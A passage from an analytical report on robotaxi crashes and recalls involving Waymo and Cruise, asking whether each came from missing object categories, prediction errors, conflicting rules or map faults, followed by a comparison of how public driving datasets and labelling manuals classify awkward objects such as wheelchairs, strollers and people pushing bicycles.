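This is evidence of a gap of the composite kind. "Truck" and "pickup" were adequate labels for the two parts, and perfect measurements of position and speed would not have helped if the software applied a rule that predicted the pickup would leave the lane. The software lacked a relation between the two vehicles that allowed for a badly hitched load. One could equally call this a prediction error, since a forecast that continued the pickup's measured motion would have been right without any concept of towing. A chance sensor fault in one car is an unlikely explanation, because two cars with the same software hit the same pickup.

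Waymo updated all 444 affected systems between 20 December and 12 January. It describes the fix only as a new software release, so outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers added a rule for towed vehicles or changed how the software predicts the movement of vehicles in general.

On 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran into the back of an articulated city bus after its software wrongly predicted how the bus's two connected sections would move. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software perceived both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. Then the bus slowed. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow, so the car braked too late.

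The Drive's *Cruise recalls all of its autonomous cars after bus crash* (2023) reported that the impact occurred at about 10 mph (16 km/h). It also said the car could not "see" the bus's rear section, but according to the filing, that was the part in view. Cruise called the crash a fender-bender and said no one was hurt, according to the Associated Press' *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus* (2023).

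The software had a category for the bus and represented it as two linked sections, which is more detail than many taxonomies offer. Each of its default assumptions was also reasonable by itself, since things that pass out of sight usually keep moving and the back of a bus follows the front. But the software gave more weight to an assumption about the hidden front section than to the visible rear section slowing down directly ahead. A cruder system that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle might well have braked in time.

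Cruise traced the problem to a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. An ontology gap can therefore appear when engineers change how a system represents an object, as well as when they leave something out. A prediction error explains the crash just as well, and the crash described in the filing counts as an ontology gap only because the definition includes relations and defaults. Cruise updated its 300 systems two days after the collision and reported that the problem had caused no other collisions and would not recur.

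### Poles, gates and chains

Objects that never go anywhere should be easier, since there is no motion to forecast. On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley, with no passengers, when it drove into a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
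- The perception software gave the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near it that the car would react to and avoid.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. That would make it a graded version of Autoware's OVER_DRIVABLE label for things like leaves. If so, the software had detected the pole but rated it as something the car could hit without much harm.

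The last condition makes such faults harder to find in advance. If a parked car had stood beside the pole, the Waymo car would have steered around both, and the recording would have looked like good driving. A fleet could pass many badly scored poles without giving an engineer any reason to check the scores.

The filing is only weak evidence of an ontology gap. The software could have given the pole a high damage score, which by Waymo's own list of conditions would have prevented the collision, so the low score looks like an ordinary error on a known scale. The missing hard road edge on the map explains the crash equally well. It would have kept the car away whatever the score, and leaving it out is a natural mistake in an alley, where poles can stand on the drivable surface instead of behind a kerb. Waymo improved the software's response to poles and similar permanent objects, and added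 the missing edges to the map. All 672 systems received both changes within about two weeks, so it is unclear from the remedy which one mattered more.

NHTSA was already investigating Waymo when the pole collision happened, having opened a case earlier that month on 22 reports. Seventeen of these were collisions, including cars hitting gates, chains and parked vehicles. NHTSA soon added nine similar reports. According to Claims Journal (2024), NHTSA thought a competent driver would have clearly seen and avoided the objects involved in several of the collisions.

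A year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 systems. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) refers to 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes them to the way its system detected the object or the way it responded to the detection, a description broad enough to include almost any fault between the sensors and the brakes.

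A chain is hard for a laser scanner to detect. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres, and much of a chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between them. A gate is large enough to detect, but it blocks the road only when closed, and a barrier arm can open or close while the car waits.

In May 2024, a Waymo car in Tempe turned into a university car park and hit a chain hanging at the entrance, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the company's mandatory report to the regulator. Another report on Platform Aeronaut describes a Waymo car in Los Angeles that stopped for a closed barrier arm in July 2025, then moved forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) and touched it. A sensor limit could explain the crash with the chain, but it is a poor explanation for the one with the arm, which the car had evidently detected because it stopped. Labelling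 the arm a "gate" would not have been enough unless the software also tracked whether the gate was open.

The Los Angeles collision happened after the remedy, a software release that Waymo rolled out to its whole fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024. Waymo says the release significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. The last of the 16 happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and Waymo does not specify which version that car was running. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing two Waymo recalls and its own analysis of the data (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*). By then the agency had counted 367 reports of all kinds, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*).

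### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In the most serious of these robotaxi crashes, the software had to categorise a collision. At about 9:29 p.m. a woman was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

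The public record is unusually full. Cruise (2024) filed a long report with California's utilities regulator, including a root-cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. The analysis is limited as evidence. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre at Stanford, points out that it is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University merged the timelines from different parts of the report in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He had no outside funding for the work, but he depended on the same redacted material.

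The times below are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | On the road | In the Cruise car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | She walks towards the junction | Labels her a pedestrian and begins to track her |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She enters the crosswalk and crosses the Cruise car's lane | Forecasts that she will be clear in time; the car accelerates |
| −4.8 | She is in the Nissan's lane, where she soon stops | Forecast paths for her and the Nissan could meet; no response |
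| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | Still labels her a pedestrian; the car continues at 28 km/h |
| −2.0 to −0.3 | The Nissan carries her forward, then throws her off | Label and track come and go |
| −0.78 | She lands 6.5 metres ahead of the Cruise car | Last chance to avoid her by braking; the car does not brake |
| −0.25 | She is on the road just ahead | Detects occupied space, steers right and brakes |
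| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h | Registers a side collision |
| 1.8 | The car stops, then starts again | Begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins as her body resists the car | Traction control reacts |
| 5.8 | The car is still dragging her | Registers a malfunction and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | Stationary |

The software correctly classified the pedestrian and tracked her well until the Nissan struck her. According to Exponent, it checked whether her path or the Nissan's would conflict with the Cruise car's, but did not check whether the two might hit each other. This suggests that the software lacked a category for collisions between other road users. The information needed to predict this collision was available two seconds before it happened.

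Koopman argues that several signs of danger should have made the car cautious, including a pedestrian stranded in a traffic lane and then a visible impact a few feet away. He also objects that the car more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. That is a fault in a driving rule, and adding an object category would not have fixed it. Exponent judges that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but accepts that some drivers would have braked or swerved on seeing the Nissan hit her.

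After that impact, the software could neither classify her reliably nor track her accurately. The car braked anyway because it detected that something occupied the space ahead. Koopman counts the braking among the things that went right and credits a presumption that the unknown object might be a vulnerable road user (a person outside a vehicle). The passages he cites describe that presumption only for the response after a collision. Exponent attributes the braking just to the occupied space.

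On either account, Cruise's default for unknown objects was safer than Uber's, which treated "other" objects as static and ignored them unless they lay directly in the car's path. By the last quarter of a second, Uber's rule would also have counted the pedestrian as an obstacle, since she was directly ahead. The larger difference was that, after an impact, Cruise's software treated anything it had not identified as a motor vehicle or other large object as though it were a person who needed protection.

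The cautious default did little to protect her before the impact. Between the last chance to avoid her and the first braking command, the car travelled more than four metres and sped up slightly. Braking then reduced its speed by only 0.5 mph (0.8 km/h) before it hit her. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the car "braked aggressively", but Koopman reads the graphs as showing that the hard braking came only after contact.

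### The wrong type of impact

The car's response depended on how its software categorised the collision. The software sorted impacts by the object involved and by location (front, rear, left or right), which it worked out from tracking information from just before contact. At that moment the lidar sensors serving the collision software had almost no view of her, apart from one raised leg bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. This led it to choose an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over, instead of the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal impact.

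The software had the right category for this collision, and using it would have led to a safe response. By the test of the best available label, the side-impact error was therefore an ordinary error on a known category, and a sensor limit contributed to it. According to Exponent, the software's error about the pedestrian's position contributed to the decision to pull over, but its on-and-off classification of her did not, because it treated every unidentified object like a pedestrian after a collision.

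The list of locations may still have been incomplete. As Exponent describes it, the software, like a closed-set classifier, had to choose one of four sides even when the evidence for all of them was poor. A fifth option, "location uncertain", with an instruction to stay put, would have been safe here. Text around this part of the analysis is redacted, so the software may have had some measure of uncertainty that the public version omits.

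A map error also contributed. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, as the manoeuvre required, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map. The software therefore rejected the position, and the car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. With a correct map, it might have stayed where it was despite the wrong impact type. Cruise describes the map error as a contributing factor, not a leading cause. Koopman responds that map errors are inevitable and a car has to be safe in spite of them.

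The seven seconds in which the car dragged her are the strongest evidence of a gap. One of its side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because the resistance of her body made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others, which the software registered as a fault in the car. Dan Luu, in his notes on the investigation, describes it as a failed wheel-speed sensor and adds that the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

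Cruise had five "degraded states", from a minor fault that could wait until the end of the shift to a total loss of primary driving functions. All five describe malfunctions of the car. When a person was trapped beneath a car, the software treated this as a malfunction and assigned a state that happened to require the car to stop.

Designers could also fix this failure without adding a category for trapped people. If the software had tracked her accurately, the planner would have had data showing a pedestrian in the way of any movement. Koopman calls this failure the "vanishing pedestrian", because the car behaved as if she had ceased to exist once tracking failed. He would have the car stay still until the software or a remote operator had accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling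 over. Koopman's rule requires the software to remember that a pedestrian was there a moment ago, even if it can't label the woman's legs. The software in the Tempe crash had also discarded this kind of memory.

Cruise recalled 950 systems. After a three-week review of driving data and simulations, it estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles (16 million to 160 million kilometres). It said the fault could be triggered by a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the collision detection software and said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall report mentions no change to how the software predicts collisions between other road users or tracks a person whom another vehicle has just hit.

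## Incidents in which the car recognised the hazard and still responded wrongly

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove past while the lights were still on. The software had recognised the buses. Over the next year Waymo also recalled its software over flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. A better list of categories might have helped in some of these cases, but in others the car had an adequate category and the software ranked its rules badly.

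### Two rules for one school bus

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's software had a rule for this, but it also had a rule against impeding priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car yielding to a school bus could calculate that it was impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

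A car should make room for a bus that is pulling out and stay still for a bus with its stop arm out. These rules conflict only if the software treats the car as holding up a bus that is still loading. The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and cars began to drive on while buses were still loading.

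Testing the classifier would not have found this fault, because a school bus could get the same correct label before and after the update. Testing the prediction software alone might also have missed it, since a slightly wrong guess about a bus driver's intentions is harmless unless another rule acts on it. To find the conflict in advance, engineers would have had to list every rule that the label "school bus" triggers and check what happens when two of them apply at once.

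The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded in. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. They found that the software put keeping out of other vehicles' way above staying still for a school bus. Waymo installed a fix for this on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall covering 3,067 systems on 10 December. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations issued between 25 September and 14 November, and said there had been no collisions.

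A more detailed label, such as "school bus with its stop arm out", would probably have added little, since the car was already yielding to the bus when it moved off. This is still an ontology gap by the test of the best available label, and an example of one object with two conflicting roles. Designers could close such a gap by ranking the two rules, as Waymo did, or by changing the categories so that a school bus leaves the priority group whenever its lights are flashing. The car would behave in much the same way under either method. Ranking is safer in one respect, because it also covers cases where the car is holding up a different priority vehicle, such as a city bus behind it.

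### Whether the school-bus fix worked

In December 2025, Waymo called its recent software fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the last car got the recall fix, an empty Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up pupils. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different failure from the one that the recall addressed. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Four human drivers had already passed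 the bus, and a fifth passed it after the Waymo car did.

The question shows that the system had a category for this exact situation, so a longer list of labels would not have helped. The car was evidently uncertain, and it acted on the remote worker's wrong answer. Waymo could require its cars to stay put while their own sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the remote worker answers, but a car could then get stuck in front of a bus with a broken arm. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account does not include how strong the car's own evidence was.

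On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

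"A majority" is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. Roughly 50 weeks then passed before NHTSA opened the query, perhaps 35 of them in term time. If the agency counted incidents up to that day, and the weekly rate never changed, then

$$\frac{35}{35 + 9} \approx 80\%$$

of the incidents would fall after the fix. A share of 60 per cent would therefore mean that the weekly rate had dropped by more than half. The total is not public, so nobody outside can do this sum with real figures.

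Still, Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after a recall that was meant to stop it. The later incidents may have other causes, as the one in January seems to. According to Waymo's chronology, its engineers were investigating an increased rate of these incidents in October. This suggests that the cars sometimes passed school buses before the August release as well, so the release may not be the only cause.

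### Water that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, during extreme weather. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed.

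So the software had a category for the hazard, unlike the car in the invented case of the flooded underpass. Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping, and limits it to faster roads. It does not explain why speed mattered, but a plausible reason is that stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous, since another driver may run into the stationary car. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, W the harm of driving into deep water, and S the harm of stopping for water that turns out to be shallow. A planner that minimises expected harm stops when

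$$p \cdot W > (1 - p) \cdot S, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{S}{S + W}$$

Suppose W is 20. The car stops if p is above about 5 per cent on a quiet street, where S might be 1, but only if p is above 33 per cent on a fast road, where S might be 10. A car that estimates a 20 per cent chance of deep water would therefore stop on the street but drive on along the fast road, even though its label and confidence are the same. Waymo has not disclosed whether its software works like this. If it does, the fault was in the weights, and a new label would not have changed them.

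A finer scale of water depth might have helped, because "potentially untraversable" covers both a deep puddle and a river. But the car would need a way to measure depth, and a laser scanner cannot reliably detect the road beneath muddy water. To estimate the depth, the car would have to compare the waterline with the road height stored in its map.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. It did not change the categories or the priorities. The recall covered 3,791 systems. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it asked for an amended report because Waymo had not yet described a final remedy.

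### Construction zones on freeways

Thirteen Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, and the evidence on whether they recognised the hazard is mixed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo states that these cars did not recognise the signs.

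On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a neighbouring lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says this happened because its software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

In the Phoenix cases, the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs, so no ranking of rules would have prevented the incidents. Waymo does not say whether its software had a category for such signs and missed these, which would be an ordinary error, or had no such category. Either way, the zones were planned in advance, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars out.

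The "and/or" in the Bay Area account covers two different faults. Suppose cones stand 15 metres apart along the edge of a closed lane. Software that treats them only as small obstacles will find empty gaps about three car lengths long, and an occupancy map will show the lane behind them as free space. To recognise the closure, the software has to represent that the row of cones closes the lane. If Waymo's software lacked this relation or failed to apply it, better categories could have helped.

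Even if the software recognises the closure, the planner might rank a truck drifting towards the car as the greater danger and move into the coned lane to avoid it. That could be the right choice for a second or two, but staying there at freeway speed with workers ahead would be wrong, and fixing that fault would mean changing the planner's priorities. From the roadside, it would look the same as a failure to recognise the closure. Waymo could tell the two faults apart by checking its logs to see whether the software had marked the lane as closed before the car moved over, but its report does not give the results for the seven cars.

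In the original June version of the report, Waymo promised software improvements in general terms. The July version lists better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for them over other freeway hazards, and a lower speed when the car detects that it may be in one. The lower speed is perhaps the most useful change, because the car can slow down without being confident that it is in a construction zone. Waymo had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

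After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving, put some operational measures in place and lifted the restriction. The May events followed. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman calls this the company's third quick fix to be followed by further incidents, after those for floods and school buses. He argues that Waymo should have investigated thoroughly after the first car on 11 April, though he notes that it does not disclose whether it did. His criticism fits a general difficulty with such repairs, which is that a measure aimed at missed ramp signs in Phoenix does not help a car that swerves between cones in California.

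### Closed lanes and hand signals in November 2026

Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes followed the June remedy, between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes coned off for construction. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the 11 incidents.

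California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country. On 19 November, Waymo filed one recall over closed lanes and another over manual traffic control. It was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

Press reports disagree about how many vehicles the November recalls cover. Rivers, drawing on the recall documents, gives 4,488 for each. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a press report that gave 3,871. That is exactly the number in the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway driving, so the reporter probably reused an old figure. The higher number also fits a growing fleet:

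| Recall | Filed | Systems covered | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | December 2025 | Fifth generation | 3,067 |
| Flooded roads | May 2026 | Fifth and sixth generation | 3,791 |
| Construction zones | June 2026 | Fifth generation, freeway-capable | 3,871 |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | Fifth and sixth generation | 4,488 |
| Manual traffic control | November 2026 | Fifth and sixth generation | 4,488 |

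The cause of the closed-lane events is less clear than their number. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes it to the California regulator, but his link leads to the recall report. Like the June report, the phrase describes failures of both recognition and response. Waymo had by then raised the priority of construction zones, so priorities alone are a less convincing explanation for the autumn events than they were in May.

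Another incident behind the California ban involved a traffic break, in which a highway patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. A Waymo car tried to pass the patrol car and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that a driver who had never seen a traffic break would probably still slow down and stay behind. The label "police car" would not be enough, because the officer gives the instruction through the car's movement. The software may have had no event category for the manoeuvre, or it may have recognised the manoeuvre and ranked it too low. Nothing Waymo has published rules out the second explanation.

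The hand-signal recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Presumably the officer had told the car to wait, since Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The software had interpreted the signal correctly, so it isn't clear that a new category or a different ranking would have helped. It needed to retain the instruction until the officer gave another one. The software in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes had likewise lost track of a person it had already detected. Waymo finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

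### What recall and crash reports leave out

The school-bus report is the most useful of these filings to engineers at other companies, because it gives them enough information to look for the same conflict in their own software: the two rules, the software release that brought them into conflict and the date of the first known event. But Waymo left the field for the cause blank, as it did in the reports on flooding and construction zones, and none of the three lists the labels that the software uses. The NTSB's investigation provides the most specific public evidence of how Waymo's system categorises school buses, which is the question that the car in Austin sent to the remote worker.

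Manufacturers write the recall reports, so they decide which incidents count as part of a defect. Waymo counted 12 citations related to its school-bus fault. The Austin school district alone knew of 20 incidents in the school year by early January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Both figures can be right, because the police don't cite every violation, Waymo left out incidents with other causes, and the district kept counting after the fix. But anyone who read only the recall report would underestimate how often the cars passed stopped school buses.

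Other people's summaries of a filing also leave out detail. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the construction-zone recall omits the distinction between failing to recognise a zone and ranking it too low. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported failures, attributes all 13 events to failures of recognition. Waymo's report supports this only for the six in Phoenix. A researcher who used the database to count perception failures could therefore overcount by up to seven.

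Crash-reporting rules do little to fill this gap. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. For example, when a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. According to NHTSA's summary, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries.

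The order does not require a report when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, because that is not a crash. NHTSA opened its first investigation into the school bus incidents in October 2025 because of media reports, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). School buses are also unusually well equipped to record such incidents. The bus in Austin carried cameras that film any vehicle passing its stop arm, and a school district collected the cases. Fire engines and road crews seldom have an equivalent, so a similar conflict of rules around them could last much longer before anyone outside the company noticed.

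Regulators and researchers who rely on recalls and crash reports learn of a misclassification only after it has affected how a car drives. If a car labels a school bus as an ordinary bus while the bus is driving along with its lights off, the car will probably respond correctly, and nobody will complain or file a report. The same mistake becomes dangerous when the bus next stops.

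## What public driving datasets count as an object

Waymo's recall reports do not list the labels its software uses, and its competitors keep theirs private too. But universities and several companies have published labelled driving data for researchers, along with class lists and often the manuals their annotators followed. Anyone can check these for missing categories before a crash happens.

### Six class lists

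Some datasets put boxes around objects, while others label every pixel of an image, so their category lists also include road, sky and buildings. The table compares six of the best known. The images in KITTI (2012) come from Karlsruhe, and those in Cityscapes (2016) come mostly from German cities. Mapillary Vistas (2017) contains street photographs from contributors around the world, and nuScenes (2019) covers Boston and Singapore. The other two come from self-driving companies, the Waymo Open Dataset (2019) from Waymo and Argoverse 2 (2021) from Argo AI, which closed in 2022.

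| Dataset | Labelled classes | Where leftovers go | Labelled but not scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 8 (boxes) | "Misc", such as trailers and Segways; "DontCare" regions | All except car, pedestrian and cyclist |
| Cityscapes | 30 (pixels) | "Static", "dynamic" and "ground", which form the void group | 11 classes, including trailer, caravan, guard rail and the void group |
| Mapillary Vistas, first version | 66 (pixels) | "Unlabeled" | "Unlabeled" |
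| nuScenes | 23 (boxes) | No general residual class | Animal, debris, wheelchair, stroller, personal mobility device, pushable or pullable object, bicycle rack, ambulance, police car |
| Waymo Open Dataset | 4 (boxes); separate lists of 23 for lidar points and 28 for pixels | "Undefined" points; "static" and "dynamic" pixels; no-label zones | Signs, in the main 3D detection ranking |
| Argoverse 2 | 30 (boxes) | No general residual class | Animals other than dogs, people directing traffic, rail vehicles, traffic-light trailers |

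The labels "misc" and "void" have no fixed meanings. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) found that dataset makers often use them interchangeably, mostly for uncommon objects or irrelevant areas. In Cityscapes, the void class "dynamic" includes movable bins, prams, wheelchairs and animals, all of which are ignored in scoring, as is the border of the image.

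The nuScenes team labelled wheelchairs, animals, strollers and debris separately but left them out of its benchmark. According to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the team merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. The *data card nuScenes*, a summary of the dataset's contents, lists 503 annotations for wheelchairs, 787 for animals, 1,072 for strollers and 3,016 for debris. Annotators labelled two frames per second, so 503 annotations amount to about four minutes of one wheelchair in view. The best argument for the cut-off is that a score based on so little footage would be very noisy.

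But the cut-off doesn't fully explain the choice. Police officers have only 727 boxes and children 2,066, and the team kept both by merging them into "pedestrian". The full name of the wheelchair class is "human.pedestrian.wheelchair", so the team could have merged it too. Perhaps they worried that including seated people on wheels would make the pedestrian class less consistent. A benchmark can also score wheelchairs, strollers and dogs as separate classes, as Argoverse 2 does.

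Datasets also leave some areas unlabeled. *Perception*, Waymo's documentation page for its dataset, describes "no-label zones" such as the opposite side of a highway, where annotators draw no boxes and the scoring makes allowance for detections there. This saves the work of labeling vehicles that a barrier normally keeps away. But a wrong-way driver or someone climbing over the barrier can start out in such a zone.

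### The same scene under different rules

Labelling manuals are more informative than class lists because they specify how annotators should handle awkward cases. *InsightSeg* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2026) reproduces Waymo's rules for pedestrians and the Cityscapes definition of a person. Scale AI, a company that labels data for others, has published its standard list of object categories in *Private Docs Introduction*, last updated in 2021. Its choices also affect people beyond its customers, since Scale reports that its work on the public nuScenes dataset included deciding on the taxonomy and writing the annotators' instructions.

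| Scene | Waymo (boxes) | Cityscapes | nuScenes | Scale's menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person pushing a bicycle | Pedestrian; the box leaves out the bicycle | Person; bicycle separate | Pedestrian; bicycle separate | "Pedestrian with object", one box around both |
| Wheelchair user | Not named; probably pedestrian | Rider | Wheelchair, not scored | "Pedestrian with object" or "wheelchair" |
| Child in a stroller | Separate boxes for child and adult, none for the stroller | Stroller is void | Stroller, not scored | "Stroller", or part of "pedestrian with object" |
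| Animal | No class | Void | Animal, not scored | "Animal": dogs, cats and others of similar size |
| Debris | No class | Void | Debris, not scored | "Movable obstacle", if too big to drive over |

Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, would be a pedestrian under Waymo's rules. She would be a "person" in Cityscapes, where annotators imagine the human moving one metre and use that label for anyone who would walk it. But in *SemanticKITTI* (2019), which adds labels to KITTI's lidar points, she would be a "bicyclist", because that class includes anyone within arm's reach of a bicycle. The class is this broad because a single lidar scan has too few points to separate the person from the bicycle.

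Software trained on SemanticKITTI could therefore classify her as a bicyclist and be correct according to the dataset's labels. If the prediction software then assumed that bicyclists follow the lane, it would repeat the forecast that failed in Tempe, even though the classification was correct. No public information connects Uber's training data to these datasets, so this example illustrates the risk rather than explaining the crash.

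*ROAD-R* (2022) labels what someone is separately from what they are doing. A person pushing a bicycle is labelled a pedestrian with the action "push object", which also covers pushing trolleys, pushchairs and wheelchairs. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) gives a rider and their vehicle separate boxes. Both approaches record more about a composite object, such as a person with a bicycle, than a single label can.

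Small differences in wording also affect how datasets label ordinary cyclists. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) discusses a rule under which anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. Taken literally, this includes a cyclist who puts a foot down at a red light. Under the Cityscapes test, the same cyclist is not a pedestrian, because they would ride the next metre.

Scale's instructions for tracks contain a rule similar to the one in Uber's software. When a cyclist dismounts and starts walking the bicycle, annotators end the "cyclist" track and begin a new one for a "pedestrian with object". *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that an object's class in nuScenes also stays the same for the whole track. Such data contain no examples of one person keeping their history through a change of label, and a tracking benchmark with this rule would count it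 as a mistake if software kept the person's identity. Engineers can still write software that carries the history across, but its output would contradict their own reference labels.

Some manuals also contradict themselves. In Scale's menu, the entry for "pedestrian with object" calls for one box around a person and the stroller they are pushing, but the entry for "stroller" requires separate labels. A pickup is a truck in Scale's lidar menu and a car in its image menu. Newer datasets have similar overlaps. In *Mixed Signals* (2025), "motorcycle" includes motorised bikes and "bicycle" includes motorised bicycles. The dataset also defines pedestrians as people "traveling on foot", which leaves out wheelchair users.

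Annotators do not always follow the manual either. An earlier paper by Vats's team, *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025), reports that Waymo's labels often violate Waymo's own guidelines, though it gives no rate. To test whether a vision-language model can apply the written rules, the team first had to pick out 101 images whose labels complied. The model's masks overlapped the correct ones by 69 per cent on average when it worked alone, and by 81 per cent when the team supplied the rules relevant to each image and had a second model check the result. In one remaining error, where rules conflicted, the model left a hand-held umbrella out of a pedestrian's mask because it applied the rule against objects larger than two metres.

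Two newer practices would make gaps in a taxonomy easier to find. *InfraParis* (2023) told annotators to mark anything uncertain as "unlabeled" and to record every new type of object they came across, which produces a running list of missing object types. *SearchAD* (2026), a dataset for finding rare objects in driving images, defines "wheelchair" to include wheelchairs with or without an occupant and lists things annotators should not confuse with one, such as strollers, walking frames and shopping carts.

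### Why the standard score misses unlisted objects

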